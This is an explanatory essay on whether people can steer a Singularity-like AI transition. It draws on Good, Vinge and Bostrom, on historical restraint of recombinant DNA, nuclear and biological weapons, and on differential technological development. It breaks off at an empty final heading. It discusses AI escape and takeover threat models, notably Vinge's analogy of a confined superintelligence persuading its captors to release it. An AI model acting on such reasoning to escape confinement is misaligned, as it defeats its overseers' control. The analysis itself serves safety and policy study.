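# Steering a Singularity-like transition toward a good outcome when control is limited

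## What a Singularity-like transition is, and what limited control over it means

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines, or people with technologically enhanced minds, surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast for existing institutions and forecasts to keep up. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article. Since the early 1990s, some writers have argued that such a transition may be impossible to prevent and have asked whether people can still make it go better. Their proposals range from changing the order in which technologies arrive to halting the most advanced AI research by treaty. How promising each proposal looks depends on what drives the transition and how long it lasts.

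The word "singularity" has several meanings, which the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes in *The Singularity* (2010). Loosely, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable results. Strictly, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses it for something in between, an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and its ability grows rapidly as a result. The strict sense comes from mathematics. A quantity grows hyperbolically when its growth rate rises with its size, and in theory such growth reaches infinity on a finite date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that real systems meet shortages and physical limits well before then, so growth slows and follows an S-shaped curve. The phrase "Singularity-like transition" covers any case in which intelligence passes the human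 level and institutions cannot keep pace, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

### Good's argument

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, described the mechanism of a Singularity before it had that name. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. It might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings."

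His best-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), came six years later. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its products could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

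The filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually drop that condition. Chalmers's quotation, for example, stops just before it. The condition matters because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would depend on its docility before they had any means of securing it. His optimism did not last. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and added that international competition made a takeover by machines impossible to prevent.

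Chalmers restated the argument in three steps so that critics can see which claims they could deny. First, there will be AI at the human level. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Anything a government or company might do to slow or stop the process counts as a defeater, so one can accept the whole argument and still think that people have a choice.

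Speed can add to the effect. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of research, and that machines take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On these assumptions, an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. That is physically impossible, but Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, which would leave a great deal of room for doubling before those limits were reached.

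The modern name for the loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then help build better ones. Its main input is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in operations or chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, the compute a dollar buys grew about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying these factors gives about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Recursive self-improvement most directly improves the algorithms. A better algorithm lets a laboratory run more models, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those models can then search for the next improvement.

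Good's argument for a runaway loop holds only if each generation of machines can make the next improvement. If every further step in ability takes exponentially more effective compute, even tenfold annual growth in that compute yields only steady progress. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, the same growth makes ability rise exponentially, and automated research could make it rise faster still. Genewein and colleagues think no one can yet say where the frictions will set in.

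### Vinge's case against prevention, and what it leaves open

Vinge (1993) adopted Good's mechanism and took up a question that Good had passed over. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA, asks whether people can avoid the transition and, if they cannot, whether they can guide events so as to survive. It defines the transition by its cause: technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge saw four ways this could happen. Such intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people closely coupled to machines, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. He drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests changes on living animals, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments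 much faster than we do would open a similar gap between themselves and us.

He wrote that it would happen if it was possible, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also accepted that it might never happen, in which case progress in computer hardware would level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design work.

His reason was competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. This is a strong claim about how states and companies behave, but he gave no historical cases to support it, and the only ban in the essay comes from science fiction. The history of other dangerous technologies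 is a better test. The argument also assumes a rival who can do the work and whom the ban does not reach. It is weaker where few actors have the means and each can see what the others are doing.

Vinge also did not think people could build such a machine and keep it confined. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed doing so, with people examining the machine's results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves under house arrest, with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and within a few such years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to its release. Vinge thought a mind that was better in kind, and not merely faster, would be a greater problem, since no one would expect a dog's mind to reach human insights however fast it ran.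 The analogy applies only if the machine wants to get out, and Good's docile machine would not.

Vinge thought competition would also undermine rules written into the machine's mind, like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted rival, and that buyers and armies would choose the rival. The later research most relevant to this argument is alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good. If an aligned system is at least as useful as an unaligned one, competition no longer favors the dangerous version. Nobody has shown that this is possible for superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that he thinks no single current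 approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Vinge nevertheless wrote that "we are the initiators." Small things set off even the largest avalanche, he argued, and people have the freedom to establish initial conditions so that events unfold in ways "less inimical than others." But he warned that, as with avalanches, the right nudge may not be clear. His own candidate was to amplify human intelligence with machines instead of building separate artificial minds. He had hoped to show that this path was clearly safer, but admitted that he could not. The revised version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), retains both the passage and its warning.

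If competition defeats any ban that takes away someone's advantage, it should also defeat any nudge that does, and Vinge did not resolve this tension. His premises leave room only for actions that sacrifice so little advantage that rivals will tolerate them, actions whose benefits to those who take them make up for any lost advantage, and actions that people take early, before the advantage at stake is large. Anyone who proposes more has to show that Vinge was at least partly wrong about competition.

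### Soft and hard takeoff

How much a nudge can do depends heavily on how long the transition takes. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may never agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff is over quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, and comes without obvious warning signs. His examples of how a hard takeoff might start include an innocent experiment with an unexpected side effect and the chaotic climax of an arms race.

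Vinge saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but had great difficulty finding any about a hard one. A hard takeoff would be more like an earthquake than a social change, "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves." In a hundred hours, or a little over four days, no legislature could pass a considered law and no two governments could negotiate a treaty, so they would have little more than the arrangements already in place. People would still have set the initial conditions, but they would have no chance to correct them once the takeoff began. In a transition lasting several years, they could notice mistakes and try something else. Vinge therefore treated the speed of the transition as worth trying to affect, though he still called bans on research futile.

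His two cases leave a wide gap between days and years. Genewein and colleagues ask whether change will be explosive, over months, or slow, over decades. They suggest that a series of transformative changes, field by field, may be a more apt picture than a single great step. A series would give institutions some practice and more than one chance to act. It would also make it easy to keep waiting for a decisive moment, because no single change would look decisive.

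### Control and influence

Control over the transition is the power to determine how it turns out. Influence is the weaker power to make some outcomes more or less likely. Vinge's arguments, if they succeed, rule out control but not influence, and by 2005 he was framing his question in terms of influence: "What can we do to make the bad versions less likely?" Chalmers likewise asks how to maximize the chances of a good outcome.

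Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and a measure such as a law lowers it to 15%. Picture a hundred worlds like ours, and assume the measure never causes a catastrophe of its own. In 80 of them, all goes well with or without the measure. In 15, the catastrophe happens regardless. In the remaining five, the measure prevents the catastrophe, though nobody living there could tell that it had. The measure removes a quarter of the risk without guaranteeing a good outcome. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in a world of eight billion people, the five-point reduction would save 400 million lives on average, which would justify a very large expense.

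A measure that raises the chance from 20% to 25% does as much harm as the other does good, and the people who vote for it may not be able to tell the two apart. They can't rerun the transition to check, so they have to ask who would act differently because of the measure and what would follow. It helps to look for a lever, meaning something that an identifiable actor can change and that alters the course of events, such as a law, a budget or the supply of chips. A rule that a particular regulator can enforce on particular data centers is a lever, unlike a general call for humanity to be more careful, but the rule may still make things worse.

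### What a mostly positive outcome requires

A mostly positive outcome is at least one in which humanity survives, people keep a real say in how they live and who governs them, and the benefits reach most people instead of a few. The early texts show why survival alone is not enough. Vinge wrote that extinction was possible but might not be the scariest possibility. He imagined minds equal to ours working as components of larger systems. Some of these minds would be humanlike but have a single-minded dedication that we would treat as an illness. He also repeated Drexler's remark that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens, and he conceded that enhancing individual people could create "a rather sinister elite." With such an elite, humanity would survive and the gains might be enormous, but most people would have little part in the gains or the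 decisions.

Alignment alone does not secure all of this. A superintelligence that does what its owners intend is aligned in one ordinary sense, but its owners might intend to rule everyone else. A transition can also involve serious losses and still turn out well. Vinge expected true technological unemployment along the way. If people live through it, share in the wealth and can vote out those who handled it badly, the outcome may well be mostly positive.

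The best possible outcome differs from the minimum standard. In the best outcome Vinge imagined, humans would become their own successors and live as long as the universe allowed. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves." That last detail fails the minimum standard, because the appearance of mastery doesn't give people a say. Vinge also doubted that ideas of good and evil would fit a world in which minds could merge and copy parts of themselves. People who disagree about these questions can still agree that they want to be alive and have a vote when they are settled. Aiming for the minimum is also less demanding, because those steering the transition need only avoid the worst outcomes and the ones that are very hard to reverse.

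Many forecasters think the transition could be close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research is no evidence that AI will soon be better than experts at nearly everything. In a November debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gave about 20%.

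## Whether earlier dangerous technologies were slowed or stopped

People have often held back from building technologies that promised an advantage. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) lists nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research among the valuable technologies that seem to have advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. These cases count against Vinge's view that competition defeats any ban on a useful technology because someone else will get it first. If that were a general rule, people would have built nearly every such technology soon after they learned how.

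A fair test needs a technology that somebody really wanted. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, looks for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Recombinant DNA, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the cloning or editing of human embryos meet this standard to very different degrees. They also differ in whether people restrained research, production or use, and in how easily a rival could cheat undetected.

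### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. This would produce recombinant DNA, a molecule that combines DNA from different organisms. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Berg that June to object. Biologists usually copied DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the bacterium might carry tumor genes into people. Berg's laboratory made the molecules that autumn but never put them into living cells.

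*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Berg's decision to give up his experiment gave an opening to Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco. By March 1973 they had copied recombinant DNA in bacteria. John Morrow, a student in Berg's own laboratory, then worked with them to copy frog DNA the same way, and Berg's group lost its claim to have been first. This is a small-scale example of Vinge's argument. But Cohen and Boyer did not use the tumor virus that Berg's experiment would have involved, so although his restraint did not delay gene cloning much, it affected which version came first.

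The formal pause began on July 26, 1974, when *Science* printed a letter from eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer. In that letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from tumor-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. They admitted they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk.

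Every laboratory observed the pause in recombinant DNA work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards and to keep deferring some experiments. Only four or five people voted against the closing statement, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, in the years after the conference. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

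The full NIH guidelines followed in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on exit. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work. At the middle level of weakening, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. European countries adopted the American rules or similar British ones without any treaty. The NIH first relaxed the substance of its rules at the end of 1978, then loosened them quickly in the early 1980s. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most.

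Several things made compliance likely. A biologist gains little from an unpublished experiment, and publishing would have revealed a violation. The NIH could also cut off a violator's funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH funding after he used recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980, even though he did so abroad, on one patient in Israel and one in Italy. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists also had a stake in advancing the science and in not leaving the rules to others. Berg doubts that the same method would work for disputes full of economic self-interest or religious conflict. Companies had barely entered the field in 1974, although Stanford's patent office was already interested.

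The feared dangers did not appear. Berg reports hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years without a documented hazard to public health, and by 1977 some of the scientists behind the original letter thought they had exaggerated. Fredrickson complains in the memoir that the rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks," because they forbade the experiments that could have measured those risks. Anyone who pauses a technology until it is proven safe needs some way to study its safety during the pause.

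### Nuclear weapons

The incentive to build nuclear weapons was far stronger, and the first attempt to control them failed. On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He opened by telling the delegates that they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under the plan, an international agency would control and inspect atomic energy so that nations could use it only for peaceful purposes. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system worked.

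The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an earlier American draft, had deliberately left out enforcement. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Baruch added penalties and insisted that no country be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused to give up its veto. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. A Department of Energy history calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution supporting the majority's plan. The United States had kept adding to its arsenal, and the Soviet Union had kept up its crash program throughout, testing its first bomb in August 1949.

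This is good evidence for Vinge. Each government understood the danger, and neither would risk the other ending up with the only bombs. Conditions for an agreement were also unusually favorable in some ways. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation from a group that runs courses on AI, suggests that radical proposals become possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. Both were true in 1946, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Governments may not get such a vivid warning about a future technology before they have to decide.

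Efforts to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons went much better. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the first five may keep their weapons for now, and all other members promise not to acquire any. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Of the countries that gave up their programs, South Africa had gone furthest, building six bombs that it later dismantled.

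The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Some governments relied on an ally's weapons instead of building their own, and others gave up because of cost or foreign pressure. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, more than half a century of slow spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who can gain from a weapon will soon have it.

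Governments could restrain nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes large, specialized plants. Inspectors can account for the material at declared sites, satellites can look for undeclared ones, and instruments around the world can detect a test. Some cheating still went unnoticed for years, as Iraq's did before 1991. Governments restrained production by new countries, but they never stopped nuclear research, and the existing powers went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

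AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading, since by then the designs and skills exist and the benefits are clear. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. Nobody prevented their invention, which took place in secret during a war, but governments have slowed their spread for decades even though the basic designs are widely known. The scarcity of fissile material probably matters more in this case than whether the technology already exists.

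### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on March 26, 1975, and 188 states have joined. But it has no system for verifying that members comply. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, attribute this partly to the difficulty of identifying a biological weapons program. A vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters and cultures, and neither has to be very large.

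The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and learned the program's real extent only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992, after nearly two decades of deception.

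Imperiale and Casadevall nevertheless call the treaty a remarkable achievement, because no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent since 1975. This is weaker evidence for the treaty than it may seem, because states had seldom used such weapons before 1975 either and had good reasons to avoid them. A disease acts slowly, depends on the weather and may spread back to the attacker's own people, and the strongest powers already had nuclear weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, before the treaty existed and without any promise from the Soviet Union, which suggests that the United States did not expect to lose much by giving it up.

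The ban on use has held where few wanted to use the weapons. The ban on research and production failed where a major power, the Soviet Union, could hide its work, and a modest military incentive was enough for it to cheat. Still, governments that kept to the treaty closed programs, and their scientists could not openly build careers on the work. Even the Soviet Union had to go to considerable trouble to keep its program secret.

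### Cloning and heritable gene editing

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Many countries soon banned human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on members to prohibit human cloning. Three decades after Dolly, there is still no confirmed birth of a human clone. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though both would make them more competitive and there is no explicit agreement to hold back.

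Restraint on human cloning has lasted well, but it has not had to overcome much competitive pressure. A government that cloned its best scientists would wait twenty years or more for the results, with no assurance that the children would share their originals' talents or interests. Most cloned animal embryos die before birth. A clinic that tried to clone a person would face a scandal if it failed and probably a prosecution if it succeeded.

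Heritable gene editing is a better test because its possible benefits are more obvious. CRISPR, which biologists began using for gene editing in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place. A change made in an embryo passes to that person's descendants. *Trust in Science* compares the early debate with Asilomar: scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban on certain uses, and then held a larger conference. They mainly sought to prevent the use of edited embryos to start pregnancies. Laboratory research on embryos continued in several countries.

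In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Nobody had stopped him, because the work needed only a fertility clinic, common laboratory equipment and willing parents. It became public because he chose to publicize it. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

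The norm and the rules did not prevent the first use, but He's announcement did not set off a race. In the years that followed, no country took it as a reason to catch up, and his own government tightened the law. A rule can survive a violation if others see the result as a crime rather than an advantage to match.

### Whether these cases are typical

People who look for examples of restraint will find them, but those examples can't show how often restraint fails, because nobody has counted all the tempting and dangerous technologies that people might have held back. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment but warns that many need much more analysis. Some may not involve restraint. For example, electric cars were as popular as gasoline cars in the United States in the 1900s, and Maas suggests that they lost partly because buyers found gasoline cars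 more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as plausible an explanation.

Maas replies that our memory is biased in the opposite direction, because we remember frightening weapons that were built better than those that were not. Few people have heard, for example, that the physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. When a government gives up on a technology, later observers also tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas accepts that this was sometimes true, but finds a few cases in which the government seems to have given up because of fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure.

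The list of known cases of restraint is too short because some went unrecorded, but this doesn't show what share of attempts succeeded. A few good counterexamples, such as the slow spread of nuclear weapons, are enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever hold back a technology with competitive advantages. Estimating the chance of restraining AI, however, requires a success rate for similar technologies, which nobody has.

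Three more detailed studies by AI Impacts help to show how much people will sometimes forgo. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarizes them:

- Geoengineering, in this case spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
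- Nuclear power spread widely, but Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethical norms and review boards kept researchers from running any until several vaccines already had approval.

Korzekwa is not sure that anyone in particular was tempted, despite the large sums. A cooler planet benefits everybody, and a company that paid for it could not charge everyone who benefited. The temptation for any one actor might be nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

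The history of American nuclear power shows how restraint can lead to more restraint. Producers usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. Nuclear plants followed that pattern until about 1970, when public opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants and the chances to try new designs. Costs then rose, which made the plants harder to justify. Regulators also have their own reasons to be cautious, because the public blames them when something they approved goes wrong and rarely thanks them when it goes well.

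This restraint was not necessarily wise, because societies can hold back the wrong technology. Korzekwa thinks public support for the present system of nuclear safety is gravely mistaken, and earlier vaccines might have saved many thousands of lives.

### Whether AI is harder to hold back

The most serious objection to using this history as a guide is that AI makes money. Maas thinks past technologies were easier to abandon when they took many years of work before making any profit, when a single institution owned the whole effort, or when the public disliked them. These conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Developers can sell each model while they work on the next, and several companies and countries compete. Korzekwa expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create than builders of nuclear plants could, and points to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

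Violations may also be harder to detect. A half-built reactor is easy to recognize, but a data center that trains an AI model may look much like one that updates a search engine. The damage also may not be proportional to the number of violations. Korzekwa notes that if one dangerous system could threaten the whole world, a regime as successful as the one for nuclear power would still be inadequate. Having nine nuclear states instead of 25 is a great improvement, but cutting the number of uncontrolled superintelligences from three to one might not help.

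Grace replies that a large incentive to build AI exists only if the builder expects to survive and profit. In an ordinary arms race, suppose that building weapons costs 1 unit and that a side with more weapons takes the other's 10 units. Each side does better by building whatever the other does. Now suppose instead that any building at all carries a 50% chance of destroying both sides' 10 units, and that if they survive, a lone builder takes everything as before. Your average payoffs are then:

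| | The other side builds | The other side does not |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You do not build** | −10 | 0 |

If you build alone, you lose 1 for building and have an even chance of gaining or losing 10, so your expected payoff is −1. You would do better to hold back as long as the other side does, but if the other side builds, you would rather build too. Both sides can therefore settle on restraint without any change in their basic interests, provided each trusts the other to do the same.

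The result depends on the probability of disaster, *p*. With the same payoffs, a lone builder expects 9 − 20*p*, so building alone stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds 45%. If the other side is building anyway, joining in is still better until *p* reaches 90%. Below 45% this is an ordinary arms race. Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented, so these thresholds don't measure the real risk from AI. But they do show why two rivals facing the same technology can behave differently. A rival that puts the risk at 60% has reason to seek mutual restraint, while one that puts it at 10% will build, which gives the first reason to build too.

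Evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for enforcement, but only if decision-makers believe it. The researchers who might have broken the limits on recombinant DNA research were often the same people who feared the result, and a laboratory accident would have hit them first. AI developers are in a similar position if they think their own systems might escape control. A developer who expects the harm to fall mainly on other people, or who thinks a rival is more careless, is more like the governments that rejected the Baruch Plan.

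Grace also objects to treating every economic force as infinitely strong. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay came from neglect rather than deliberate restraint, but it shows that even an immense benefit doesn't determine when a technology is developed. Grace thinks people make a similar mistake about restraint when they treat any temporary delay as worthless.

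On this evidence, people often delay dangerous technologies and often turn them toward safer forms, but they rarely prevent one for good. Human cloning comes closest, but the ban is only about three decades old and few people have had much reason to break it. Restraint can also end quickly. Climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, until the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Anyone who plans to hold AI back should therefore expect the restraint to end at some point and plan how to use the extra time.

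## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Holding back a dangerous technology for a few years does more good if people spend those years building protection against it. Differential technological development generalizes this idea by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon afterwards. This requires much less control than a ban, because nobody has to stop the dangerous technology permanently, and a government or a rich donor can pay for protection such as a vaccine without a rival's permission.

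The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). Like Vinge, he doubted that a ban could stop a technology with large commercial potential, and a single violation could be fatal if the technology was a tiny machine that could copy itself in the wild. But people have some control over how fast each technology develops, and sometimes over which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

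He also wanted superintelligence to come early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that once it existed it could help with everything else, for example by shortening the period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and a defense against them. Developing those machines first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen objects in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, and Nielsen wonders whether opinions about what is protective just depend on which danger people have in mind.

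Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished two kinds of risk relevant to the order in which technologies arrive. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, as the chance of nuclear war does. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and depends mostly on how well people have prepared. Suppose all other dangers together carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. Waiting ten more years to build superintelligence then adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe from those dangers, so the delay is worthwhile if the preparation cuts the step risk by more than that. People who want to hurry must believe either that the other dangers are large or that extra time would not be used well.

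### The arrival gap

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 10 and the defense against it in year 14. Each of the four years between carries a 2% chance of disaster, and the defense then ends the danger. The chance of getting through all four years is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, so the total risk is about 7.8%. A research program that brings the defense forward by two years halves the exposure and cuts the risk to about 4%.

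But the same research may also help whoever is building the dangerous technology:

| Effect of the research | Danger arrives | Defense arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research program | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Defense two years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Danger also one year sooner | Year 9 | Year 12 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Danger also two years sooner | Year 8 | Year 12 | 4 | 7.8% |
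| Danger also three years sooner | Year 7 | Year 12 | 5 | 9.6% |

The program is useful only if it brings the defense forward by more than it brings the danger forward, so it increases the risk if it speeds up the danger by more than two years. A funder who looked only at the defense would count every version as an equal success, because the defense always arrives in year 12. Delaying the danger by two years would also cut the risk to 4%, so someone who can do either should choose whichever is easier.

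The example suits dangers that people live with for years, such as engineered viruses, better than it suits superintelligence. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence would take over within weeks, extra research would help only if it got an alignment method finished before the superintelligence arrived. Finishing two years late instead of four would make no difference. Under a soft takeoff, a late method could still be useful, because people would have some time to apply it to systems they still controlled.

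### Technology coupling

*Superintelligence* calls two technologies coupled when developing one tends to lead to the other, either because the first requires the second or because the second is an obvious next step. Bostrom's main example was whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working copy on a computer. Emulation might seem a safer route to superhuman intelligence because the copy would start with human memories and motives.

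To build an emulation, however, researchers would have to learn a lot about how brains compute. Before anyone had emulated a whole brain, somebody could use part of that knowledge to build a neuromorphic AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying any particular person. Bostrom thought this might be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch, because its builders could get it working without understanding it well. Even a successful emulation would leave a second transition ahead, since emulated scientists could then build artificial superintelligence. He concluded that the case for promoting emulation was strongest for people who were very pessimistic about controlling AI and not very worried about neuromorphic AI or the second transition.

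Alignment research can have the same side effect. Nielsen and many others have argued that some of it plausibly sped up progress toward superintelligence. A common example is training with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety, including Christiano, helped develop the method as a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. But it also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, which attracted money and competitors. To know whether the work reduced the risk, we would need to know by how many years it changed each technology's arrival.

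Coupling is a reason to favor defenses that are of little use to people building the dangerous technology. A better air filter protects people from a virus without teaching anyone how to make the virus, whereas a study of which mutations would make it spread faster might help both those defending against the virus and those trying to make it more dangerous.

### Amplifying human intelligence

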